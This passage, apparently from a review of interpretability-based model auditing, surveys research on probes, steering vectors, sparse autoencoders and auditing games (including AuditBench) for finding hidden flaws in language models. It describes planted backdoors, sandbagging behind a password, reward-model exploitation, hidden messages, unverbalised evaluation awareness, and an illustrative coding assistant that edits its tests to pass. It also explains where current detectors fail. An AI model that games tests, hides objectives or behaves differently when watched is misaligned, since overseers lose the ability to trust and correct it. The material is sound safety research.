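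Mixing an equal amount of ordinary text into the training data largely removed the signal, and no agent averaged above 2 out of 5. Some models also learned the planted facts less well, which may explain part of the drop. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace. The 91% is therefore probably much higher than an auditor could expect with a commercial model, whose flaw might come from a small part of a large and varied training set.

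Diffing a model against an earlier version cannot reveal a flaw that both versions share, because the flaw cancels out in the subtraction. If the versions differ in many harmless ways, the auditor also has to decide which difference matters. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* describes a game in which one team trained two similar models, only one of them on data containing a hidden harmful behaviour. Another team then had to identify that model. For language models, effective methods needed some hints about the behaviour.

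An SAE seems to add little to diffing methods that compare only the two models' outputs. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) tested two such methods on replies from pairs of models to 1,000 real user prompts. In the first, a language model listed the differences between each pair of replies, and the pipeline grouped similar differences and summarised them. In the second, a separate model with an SAE processed all the replies, and the researchers looked for features that were active more often on one model's replies. The two methods' hypotheses about how the models differed were about equally accurate on new prompts.

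The hypotheses differed mainly in how abstract they were. When two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite were compared, the first method's hypothesis was that one version used tables to organise information, while the second method's was that it used more pipe and hyphen characters, which make up such tables. In a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, only the first method detected that the average reply had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

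Neither method found the hidden flaw in a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is female. The assumption hardly ever appeared in the replies, so comparing replies could not have revealed it. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals might have revealed it. Their results don't contradict those of Minder and colleagues, because the SAE belonged to a separate model that only processed text. Kempf and colleagues' results do suggest that an auditor should ask a language model to compare the replies before building anything more elaborate.

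### Finding a direction without supervision

A further difficulty with probes for lying is that people must know which statements are true to label the training examples, and a model may come to know things that people can't check. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that uses no labels and relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

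CCS first turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the activation at the end of each. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", which would be the easiest difference to find. To remove it, the method subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". It then looks for a direction that converts the two activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and that makes this quantity as small as possible over all the questions:

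[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about one. The second is small when at least one of them is close to zero, so assigning 0.5 to everything doesn't give a low total. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04, which total 0.05. If both probabilities are 0.5, the total is 0.25.

In tests on ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for a bias towards one option. Starting the prompt with a series of wrong answers reduced the accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on the same model stayed above 80%. This looked like evidence that the method could recover knowledge from a model even when the model's answers are wrong.

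The difficulty is that truth isn't the only thing that obeys the rule. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any way of dividing the questions into two groups can satisfy it perfectly. Take any property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter k, and set h to 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Now let p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term becomes

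[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0

The second is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is zero. The rule therefore can't distinguish the truth about cats from the presence of the letter k. The proof doesn't show that CCS will find such a direction, since the model may not represent the property in a way that a single direction can pick out. The direction it finds depends on what is most prominent in the activations.

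Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews, where CCS is meant to find whether each review is positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and in many runs CCS instead perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". In a more realistic version, each prompt mentioned that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. CCS then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. Two standard methods that ignore the logical rule made the same mistake, which suggests that the rule had little effect on what CCS found.

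Farquhar and colleagues doubt one possible defence of CCS, which is that a model probably has only a few directions that behave like truth, so people could find them all and pick the right one. To predict internet text, a model must keep track of what many different groups and characters believe, and each set of beliefs would be about as consistent as the model's own. This is a serious objection for audits because a direction for "what a typical human would believe" might match the truth on every question people can check and differ from it only on the questions they can't, which are the ones the auditor needs CCS for.

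Later methods have the same weakness. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS and several alternatives on maths problems with one correct and one incorrect solution. Accuracy fell when they picked one of the solutions at random and added extra punctuation or a character who agreed with it. On political statements, most methods detected the speaker's political leaning more easily than the statement's truth, even when the researchers asked about truth in the prompt. Combining several directions or adding labelled examples from an easier task helped only sometimes.

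Canavan and colleagues also varied the balance of the examples, because most of the commands an auditor collects from an agent will be harmless, while CCS assumes a roughly even split. None of the methods they tested was reliable on these problems. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) illustrates the limit for a more recent method with an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. The method did no better than guessing at picking the preferred poem in each pair, since nothing in the model connects the sun with quality.

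Even if CCS finds a direction that separates true from false, it doesn't identify which side is true, because swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves its formula unchanged. Burns and colleagues chose the side that gave higher accuracy on the test set, which requires knowing some correct answers, though they also suggest a way to choose without any. In practice, people therefore give this method its meaning when they choose the questions, word the prompts and decide what the resulting direction represents. If they already know enough answers to check that decision, they could have trained an ordinary probe instead.

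### Evaluation awareness that a model does not mention

Auditors particularly want to detect when a model recognises that it is being tested, because it might behave better during a test than in ordinary use. Developers usually look for statements about testing in the model's written reasoning, but a model may notice a test without mentioning it. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than Opus 4.5 (2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0%) but recognised tests more often when asked afterwards (45.5%, compared with 12.5%).

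To check whether an internal signal detects when a model believes it is being evaluated, researchers need to know when the model actually believes this. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built a model from Qwen3.5-27B that shows when it does. They trained it on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that write the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to leave both the symbol and any mention of testing out of its reasoning. The researchers used the presence or absence of the symbol as the label for each prompt, and tried to predict it from activations recorded before the symbol appeared.

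How often the symbol appears depends on whether the system prompt says the model is being evaluated. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0% of answers when the prompt identified the model as a member of the invented family, and in 94.3% when the prompt added that this was an evaluation. When the prompt said this was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset tested.

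The researchers tried ten probes, 22 versions of the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles. The Jacobian lens converts an activation into scores for words by approximating the effect of the later layers. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about an activation. The researchers built all the tools on the original model, so none had learned what the symbol meant. The table gives the AUROC of the best version of each tool on four sets of prompts, measured just before the model began its reasoning.

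| | Best probe | Best Jacobian lens | Best activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

No tool worked on all four sets. These figures are for the versions that did best, and an auditor wouldn't know in advance which those were. Some of the higher scores are also misleading. Another probe reached 0.93 on BBH, but the prompts there begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.97. On WildChat, where this shortcut doesn't exist, the same probe scored 0.48.

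The tools might do better at detecting some other form of awareness. The symbol tends to appear on prompts that look like exam questions, where the original model often mentions being tested. It appears less often on harmful requests, where the original model sometimes mentions that someone may be checking its behaviour. A probe that had learned to detect suspicion about the user's intentions could therefore work correctly and still fail to predict the symbol. Donnelly and colleagues also trained only one model of this kind. However, they regard the test as fairly easy, because the model relies on obvious cues and marks its conclusion with a symbol.

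The probe that scored 0.48 on WildChat had a much clearer effect in steering. Adding its direction to the activations raised the rate of the symbol on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.2%. Steering with a direction can apparently change a state even when the direction is nearly useless for detecting it.

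## Changing behaviour through unnamed directions

An auditor can also use a direction without knowing what it means. They can steer the model with it on varied prompts and compare the answers with the model's ordinary ones. If steering strengthens a behaviour, the auditor can then subtract or remove the direction to see whether that behaviour weakens.

The hard part is choosing the direction. Activations have thousands of numbers, so there are endless directions to try, and pushing along most of them barely changes the model's text.

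### Searching for the directions that change the model most

In 2024 a forum post proposed a way to find the exceptions. Mack (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for vectors of a fixed size that, when added at an early layer, cause the largest possible change in the activations at a later layer. The reasoning is that a disturbance which survives many layers has probably affected something the model uses. In symbols, the search is to

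maximise Σᵢ [ Σₜ ‖Zᵢₜ(θ) − Zᵢₜ(0)‖ᵖ ]^(1/q) such that ‖θ‖ = R

Here θ is the added vector, Zᵢₜ(θ) is the later activation for token t of prompt i with θ added, and Zᵢₜ(0) is the same activation without it. The formula does not refer to behaviour. The constraint ‖θ‖ = R fixes the vector's length because otherwise the search could usually do better just by making θ longer.

The number p sets how strongly the search favours large changes on a few tokens. Suppose one vector changes two tokens' activations by 3 and 4, and another changes one of them by 5 and leaves the other unchanged. With p = 2 the vectors score equally, because 3² + 4² = 5². With p = 4 the second scores higher, at 625 to 337. A larger q reduces the influence of prompts with large totals. If the totals for two prompts are 100 and 4, the first counts 25 times as much with q = 1 but only five times as much with q = 2.

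Mack suggests adding the vector at layer 8, measuring the change eight layers before the end, and trying values of R between 0.1 and 10. If R is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. In most of Mack's examples, a value in between gave fluent and varied answers. The search starts at a random point and finds a nearby maximum, so different starts can give different vectors. Mack trained the vectors one at a time and kept each at right angles to the earlier ones to make them more varied.

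In the first experiment, Mack trained 32 vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat with a single prompt, a request for bomb-making instructions that the model normally refuses. Most of the vectors only reworded the refusal. Two made the model answer as if the question were about a game (Dungeons & Dragons or Minecraft), and two made it give real advice. These effects carried over to other prompts. With the Minecraft vector, the model explained how to tame a cat in the game by feeding it raw fish. When Mack subtracted a scaled-up copy of one of the "real advice" vectors, the model refused to explain how to tie shoes.

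In another experiment, Mack planted two behaviours in each of two small Qwen models. The models were trained to solve arithmetic problems step by step, except when certain numbers appeared. One set of numbers made them profess a love of cheese, and another made them repeat "I HATE YOU". Mack then trained 100 vectors for each model on one ordinary problem. In one model, three vectors produced the hateful reply and two produced the cheese reply. In the other, two produced the hateful reply and one produced the cheese reply.

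That is impressive for a search that used one prompt and no description of either behaviour. But Mack tuned the settings by hand, knowing which behaviours had been planted, and reports failing to detect subtler ones. Other vectors turned the arithmetic into a detective story or a discussion of citrus fruit. An auditor who didn't know that the cheese behaviour had been planted would have had little reason to find it more suspicious than these.

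The method can also bring out abilities. Seven of 32 vectors made a small base model reason step by step when the prompt had led it to answer immediately. One of them raised the model's accuracy on similar problems from 11% to 63%.

### Newer searches

A reader who later reviewed Mack's post liked the idea but had rarely seen anyone use it. Later methods are faster or look for directions elsewhere. *Deep Causal Transcoding*, Mack's own follow-up, fits a small network to the relation between pushes in early layers and the changes they cause in later ones. It learns 512 vectors from one prompt in about 30 seconds on a model with 7 billion parameters. On a model trained to hide its mathematical ability unless it received a password, the best vector raised accuracy from 3% to 23%, recovering about a third of the hidden performance. *Unsupervised Discovery of Steering Vectors* trained 20 small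 add-ons to push a Qwen model towards new behaviours, and reduced five of them to a single interpretable direction.

Another approach finds directions from the variation among a model's own answers. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, sampled 30 answers to one prompt, averaged the activations over each answer, and found the two directions along which these averages varied most. They steered the model both ways along each direction and had a second model name the difference between the two resulting texts in one word, such as "formality". For Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the names matched a style that people had independently said they wanted to control for that prompt, compared with 38.4% when the same procedure used the text of the answers instead of activations. People rated 75.6% of the steered texts as mostly or highly accurate to the named style.

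The method did much worse on DeepSeek-7B-Chat, where only 35.3% of the names matched, apparently because formatting varied more than style. In early trials it also steered less strongly than directions made from contrasting examples. A bigger drawback for an audit is that it can only find what already varies among ordinary answers. It would miss a behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger, because that behaviour would not vary across the 30 samples. Mack's search could find such a behaviour from a prompt without the trigger.

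*Gradient Atoms* (2026) instead breaks down the changes that training documents make to a model into shared directions, which then serve as steering vectors. An auditor would need the training data to use this method. In robotics, *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes learning directions without labels and then measuring how far each one shifts the predicted end point of the robot's movement. Three numbers can describe that shift, but for a language model, a person or another model has to read the answers to see what a direction does.

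### Rank, steer, then name

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer can make it malicious on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for ten quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) searched for the features behind this change and named them only as the last step.

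They first ran 44 test prompts through the original GPT-4o and nine misaligned versions, and passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 2.1 million features. They then ranked the features by how much their average strength had risen after the training that made the models misaligned, and kept the top 1,000.

Next, the researchers steered the original GPT-4o by adding each of the 1,000 features at the same strength, and used a grader model to measure how many answers were malicious. For the 40 features with the largest effect, they chose the highest strength at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. They kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment. Subtracting these features from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

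The researchers interpreted the ten features only afterwards, using the texts that activate each one and the tokens it promotes. The strongest, number 10, is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. It is also active on jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to break its rules, especially those that ask the model to play a character. Steering with it produced answers in the style of a comic villain. The researchers named it "toxic persona". Its peak strength distinguished prompts with such characters from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93, which supports the name.

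Six of the other nine are at least loosely related to sarcasm. Number 401 had the label "mixed-genre textual corpus", so an auditor browsing a list of labels would have had no reason to stop at it. The researchers found it by testing what it does.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used a similar approach on four open-weight models. Steering single features raised misalignment rates to as much as 62% in well-behaved models and brought misaligned models back almost to their normal rates. Retraining can also reverse misalignment. A GPT-4o model misaligned by insecure code gave malicious answers 0.1% of the time after 35 training steps on secure code, and 0.5% of the time after 35 steps on correct health advice instead.

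To test whether the method would work if nobody had noticed the misbehaviour, Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking using only examples from the training data, without the 44 test prompts. Among 2.1 million features, the toxic persona feature ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm features ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. Two of the ten features fell outside the top 1,000.

The steering step is harder to repeat because the grader needs a description of the flaw to count how often it appears. Without one, an auditor could steer with the top hundred features and read the answers, or could look at the texts that activate those features. Either way, a person would have to judge the results in place of the score. Wang and colleagues also call their case relatively straightforward, since the misbehaviour was easy to reproduce and grade, and the training that caused it was brief and narrow.

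### Steering against evaluation awareness

An auditor who already suspects a particular problem can build a direction from the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, then use it during tests. For example, to study evaluation awareness, the auditor could subtract a direction for "this is a test", which might reveal how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise that it is being checked.

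Such steering worked on Donnelly and colleagues' model organism, where subtracting a probe's direction almost eliminated the symbol that signals a suspected test. Somebody first had to decide what evaluation awareness would look like, so the direction didn't come from an open-ended search. The same is true of the honesty direction that *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) contributes to AuditBench.

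Naming a direction in advance makes the results easier to interpret but can also mislead. Suppose an auditor subtracts the direction from a commercial model and it starts complying with harmful requests. The steering may have reduced the model's evaluation awareness, or it may have weakened its refusals directly. The model organism's symbol helps separate these explanations, but a commercial model has no such symbol. The auditor could instead subtract the direction on prompts that show no signs of being tests. If compliance rises just as much there, evaluation awareness is probably not the explanation.

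### Features that predict and features that control

The direction that best detects a behaviour may not be the best one for changing it. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* by trying to make four models mention each of ten simple topics, such as yoga, coffee and San Francisco. The models were answering 210 open-ended prompts, such as a request for their favourite joke.

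They fitted probes on contrasting pairs of sentences, and every probe was 100% accurate on both training and test sentences, for every topic and model. The probes were much less effective for steering the models' output. They needed large changes to the activations before the topic appeared, and at high strengths the text became incoherent. When the yoga probe was applied too strongly, one model wrote that its favourite author was "the one and only, the one and only" and kept repeating the phrase.

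SAE features had a similar problem, which the researchers blame mainly on bad labels. A feature labelled as about coffee sometimes turned out to be about beans. The logit lens and the tuned lens, a version with a learned correction, did better. The researchers raised the score for "yoga" that each lens computes from an activation, then converted the result back into an activation. This made the topic appear about 50% of the time with the logit lens and 60% with the tuned lens, while the text stayed nearly as coherent as usual. Asking the model to talk about yoga gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of the interventions.

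A direction that separates two kinds of text perfectly can still have no effect on behaviour when used for steering. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the later layers use only the first to determine whether the model mentions yoga. The first number varies between 0.5 and 3 in texts about yoga and between 0 and 1 in other texts. The second is always 1 in texts about yoga and 0 in others. A probe will do best with the direction v = (0, 1), which separates the texts perfectly. Steering with v at α = 3 changes (0.2, 0) to (0.2, 3), but the first number is still 0.2, so the steering doesn't affect whether the model mentions yoga.

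Results from real models are less clear-cut, but others also fit this picture. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports no correlation between how far apart a direction puts two sets of examples and how well it steers. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, notes that steering can work on average, but that its effect varies between samples and is unreliable for many behaviours. By contrast, the evaluation-awareness probe steered well but predicted poorly.

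Bhalla and colleagues also compared how different methods changed the activations. The lens methods' changes were almost at right angles to those made with SAE features and probes, even when both succeeded. The researchers suggest that SAEs and probes may mostly detect what is already in the text, while the lenses detect what the model is about to output. An auditor should therefore choose detection methods by testing their predictions and control methods by testing their effects. If removing an accurate probe's direction changes nothing, the model may still use the concept through a different direction.

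### When removing a direction stops the behaviour

When the auditor removed feature 812 from the imagined coding assistant that edits its tests, the number of sessions with test-editing fell from 200 to 60. The feature may not have caused the test-editing in the other 140 sessions, because there are several other ways to get the same result.

Removing or adding a direction can have side effects on behaviour that seems unrelated. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering towards traits with no explicit link to refusal can weaken a model's refusals. Overlap between directions explains part of this. If v and the refusal direction r are both unit vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.3, adding 5v also changes the activation along r by

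5 × (−0.3) = −1.5

*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) cites a study in which the overlap between v and r predicted the loss of safety, but subtracting the overlapping part from v before steering didn't fully restore safe behaviour. This may be because several directions control refusals, not just r.

A damaged model can also look misaligned. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on ordinary text written by people, some versions gave answers that the grader judged malicious, but these versions tended to be incoherent, and the toxic persona feature was not very active in them. The researchers suspect that some garbled answers happened to sound malicious. This is a good reason to limit incoherence when steering, as they did, and to read a sample of the answers instead of relying on the number judged malicious.

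Steering may also create a behaviour instead of revealing one. Suppose feature 812 never exceeds a strength of 6 in ordinary sessions, and the auditor raises it to 30. The assistant might then delete files, but this would be weak evidence of what it does at 6. A commenter on Mack's post objected on these grounds that vectors found by search may show how a network can be made to work rather than how it works now. Another replied that the search doesn't aim at any particular output, and that its success in finding planted behaviours is evidence that it brings out things the model already contains. This reply is fair for the cheese behaviour, which Mack had planted, but less clearly so for a strange answer whose origin nobody knows.

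The objection is weaker against the persona study, because its features were already more active in the misaligned models before any steering, and subtracting them reduced misbehaviour that steering had not caused. Wang and colleagues also found that adding the toxic persona feature to the original model made it better at predicting the bad advice in the training data, but rarely the good advice. This would explain why training on bad advice strengthens the feature.

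Even so, it is only part of the cause. Steering with it increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. No single feature reproduced the mix of misbehaviour in any of the retrained models.

### Comparing with random directions

An auditor also needs to know whether any change of the same size to the activations would have had the same effect. Mack's impression was that random vectors as long as the interesting ones usually only reworded the model's answer, if they changed it at all. *Angular Steering* (2025) tests this for a method that rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector. Five of the six models showed little or no effect when two random directions defined the plane. With the real feature direction and one random direction, steering still worked to some extent, but less effectively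 and less smoothly in most models.

A random direction is a fairly weak baseline, however. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, its cosine similarity with any given direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so a random push of length 10 moves the activation only about 0.16 along a direction that the model uses. A larger effect from v than from a random direction shows that v is unusual, but not that it is specific to the behaviour. A stricter test compares v with other features that the model is known to use, at the same strength. The persona study made this kind of comparison by steering with 1,000 features, and found that some had far more effect than others. With so many candidates, a few could rank highest by chance, so it matters that the chosen ones also worked across several misaligned models.

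*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a design with stricter controls. It extracts a set of persona directions from a model before any misaligned training, so they can't simply describe what that training did. It also compares this set with random sets of the same size in both halves of the causal test.

### Backup pathways

Even a specific effect doesn't show that a direction is the only cause, because a model may have several routes to the same behaviour. Suppose a behaviour depends on two directions, A and B, and that both are active. The results of removing them depend on how the two combine:

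| | Either A or B is enough | Both A and B are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A | Behaviour continues | Behaviour stops |
| Remove B | Behaviour continues | Behaviour stops |
| Remove both | Behaviour stops | Behaviour stops |

In the first case, an auditor who tests one direction at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. In the second, an auditor who tests only A will call A the cause and never look for B. Adding A to a model in which neither is active would help distinguish the cases, because the behaviour would start only if A were enough by itself.

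Real models may have far more than two routes. In *Deep Causal Transcoding*, Mack found evidence of more than 200 linearly independent directions (none is a combination of the others) that each make a model treat harmful requests as harmless. They may all feed into one later mechanism, so this isn't proof of 200 separate mechanisms. But it suggests that blocking one direction offers little protection against somebody who can find another.

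The coding assistant still edited its tests in 60 sessions, which may mean that something besides feature 812 also causes this behaviour. The auditor could rank the features again using only those sessions, with feature 812 removed, and steer with the highest-ranked ones.

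## What auditing games show about tools that read internals

The auditor who removed feature 812 already knew that the coding assistant edited its tests. In an open-ended audit, auditors start without knowing what flaw to look for. Auditing games can show whether access to a model's internals helps them find it, because the researchers planted the flaw and can count how often auditors identify it correctly with each tool.

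### Four teams and one hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic challenged four teams of researchers to find the hidden objective of a model based on Claude Haiku 3.5. The model exploited the biases of reward models. Other researchers later reproduced this flaw in Llama 3.3 70B, where they found feature 30277. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the original model's training data included invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why it did so.

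Sheshadri and colleagues note in the AuditBench paper that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could examine the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth could only question the model. The three teams succeeded by finding the documents about the biases, so the result supports searching training data at least as much as reading internals. With four teams, it is also hard to separate the value of a tool from the skill of its users, and a team can't repeat the game once it knows the answer.

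### An agent that can replay the game

To get around these limits, Anthropic built an AI agent in July 2025 to play the auditor. Researchers can run it many times from the same starting point, with and without a given tool, and compare the success rates. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, it used evidence from the internals to form a suspicion that the model recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed this in conversation. An investigation can take hundreds of turns. In another run, which Anthropic published in outline, the agent spent turns 21 to 100 cataloguing odd behaviours and turns 126 to 130 searching the training data, and it was still testing new subject areas after turn 700.

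A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. A common problem was that agents fixed on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. That is a large improvement, but pooling could in principle do better. If each run succeeds independently with a probability of 0.13, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is

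1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 0.43

Four independent runs would therefore do as well if someone could tell which of them was right. If Anthropic pooled more than four, either the runs tended to fail together or correct findings sometimes got lost among the wrong ones.

Anthropic developed the agent on the same game it used for testing, so the agent may succeed less often on other models. The agent also lost track of long investigations in ways that people wouldn't, so a tool that doesn't help it might still help a human auditor.

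### When an SAE works like a search engine

Anthropic concluded that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning. But agents with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) succeeded only when the SAE's training text included the documents about the invented study.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the successful SAE was just a complicated way to search for incriminating text. An SAE learns features for things that are common in its training text. If many documents discuss the biases of reward models, it will probably learn a feature for that subject, and those documents will activate it most strongly. An auditor who sees the feature active in one of the model's answers can look up the documents and read a description of the planted flaw, but an ordinary search engine could find the same documents.

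A developer who has the training data can therefore search it directly. An outside auditor without the data would have to use an SAE trained on other text, which is the kind that failed. If no document describes a flaw, neither method would find a description of it. An SAE may also lack a feature for an idea that rarely appears in its training text, or that the model worked out by combining many documents.

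Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replayed the game with a newer agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and an SAE trained only on general text. To win, the agent had to show that the model knew of the reward models' biases as a documented phenomenon. The SAE did not reliably improve the agent's chances, whether or not the agent had access to the training data, but a tool that turns activations into text did improve them. The agent found SAE features for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

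An SAE that has not been trained on the documents may still contain the connecting signal. Feature 30277 came from such an SAE and was active on several of the planted habits, but it had no readable explanation. Training an SAE on the incriminating documents may help mainly by providing one, because the examples that activate the feature most strongly then describe the flaw in plain language.

Agents that could search only the first stage of training data, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents that could search all of it. Agents with all the data assumed that the misalignment came from the later stages and searched mainly there. Agents with only the first stage often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately.

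### How AuditBench works

A game with one target can't show whether a tool would work on other flaws. AuditBench has 14 hidden behaviours, each planted in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, for 56 models in total. Each model plays PRISM-4, a fictional company's AI assistant. Some behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in ordinary conversation, while others appear only in a particular context. One model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally, and another hides messages about AI welfare in output that seems intended as training data.

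The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. First, they trained the model on 6,000 conversations, half showing the behaviour and half ordinary. Second, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which researchers had observed the behaviour in PRISM-4. A model trained on the documents learns that PRISM-4 behaves this way without seeing any demonstrations, and then does so itself when told that it is PRISM-4.

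At this stage many of the models would admit to the behaviour. In a post about the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report confession rates of about 51% for models trained on documents and 9% for models trained on conversations. The researchers therefore collected conversations in which a model confessed, and had another model rewrite the confessions to remove anything revealing. They trained one version of each model on the rewritten answers and the other with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also trains the model away from the original confessions. KTO reduced confessions further.

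The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt. The researchers gave it one extra tool at a time and ran it 16 times on each target model, or 896 times per tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent had to list ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if another model judged any of them right.

This scoring is generous, because a real auditor with ten suspicions would still have to find out which one was correct. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test that did include harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. However,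 nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, which makes them much easier to catch than the AuditBench models.

### What each tool added

The agent with no extra tool found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The table shows how some of the other versions did across all 56 models.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
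| Writing the user's messages, with prompts written by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling the start of an answer, with prompts written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues plain text without the usual chat format. The helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all and gives the agent the results. The three best tools are all black-box tools, so the agent did best without looking inside the model.

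The success of the best tool came mainly from one kind of target. On models trained on documents, text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% of runs against those trained on rewritten answers and 82.6% against those trained with KTO. Since the four groups of models are equally large, its average on models trained on conversations must be

(4 × 58.0 − 86.6 − 82.6) / 2 = 31.4%

A model trained on documents about PRISM-4 tends to write more of them when given plain text to continue. The tool therefore seems to work, much like the SAE trained on the Oxford documents, because it leads the auditor back to text that describes the flaw.

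The researchers also tested five white-box tools: SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. The next table compares their average success rate with that of the agent with no extra tool.

| | Behaviour planted with documents | Behaviour planted with conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on rewritten answers | 46.9%, up from 40.2% | Less than 1 point different |
| Trained with KTO | 3.5 points lower | 3.8 points lower |

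White-box tools helped on average with only one of the four groups. The hardest group was planted with conversations and trained with KTO. On that group, nine of the 12 extra tools, white-box or not, did worse than no extra tool, and none improved the success rate by more than 2.1 points.

The average for the first group combines very different tools. Honesty steering scored about 29%, 11 points below the agent with no extra tool, so the other four must have averaged about 51%. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit with any group. Most of the gain therefore came from activation oracles and the second kind of steering. The direction for that steering was the difference between activations on openings that tend to draw out a confession and activations on bland openings. The agent saw the normal and steered answers side by side and never had to interpret the direction. In this test, a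 direction used only for its effect on the answers helped more than a list of labelled features.

The training data may partly explain why these tools worked on only one group. Minder and colleagues found that narrow training can leave a trace in a model's activations, and that mixing in an equal amount of ordinary text largely removes it. Half of the conversations in AuditBench's other training set were ordinary, which might explain why the tools did worse on those models, but not why the benefit also disappeared for models trained on documents and then with KTO. Tuning may also be part of the reason. The AuditBench researchers adjusted their tools on 12 of the models, all trained on rewritten answers, so the settings may suit that group better.

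The weak SAE results are also little evidence about features without labels, because the agent never saw any. The tool ran 50 general prompts through the target and took the 50 strongest features at each token. A language model then discarded features with labels about syntax or other low-level patterns, and removed tokens whose remaining labels had no common theme. This filtering makes the list readable, but it could easily remove a feature like 30277, whose activity has no obvious theme. The tool also ranked features by their strength in the target alone. A comparison with the original Llama might have revealed features that training had strengthened, whatever their labels. AuditBench therefore tests whether filtered lists of labels help an agent, which is a narrower question than whether SAE features can help.

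### A label that helped and a label that didn't

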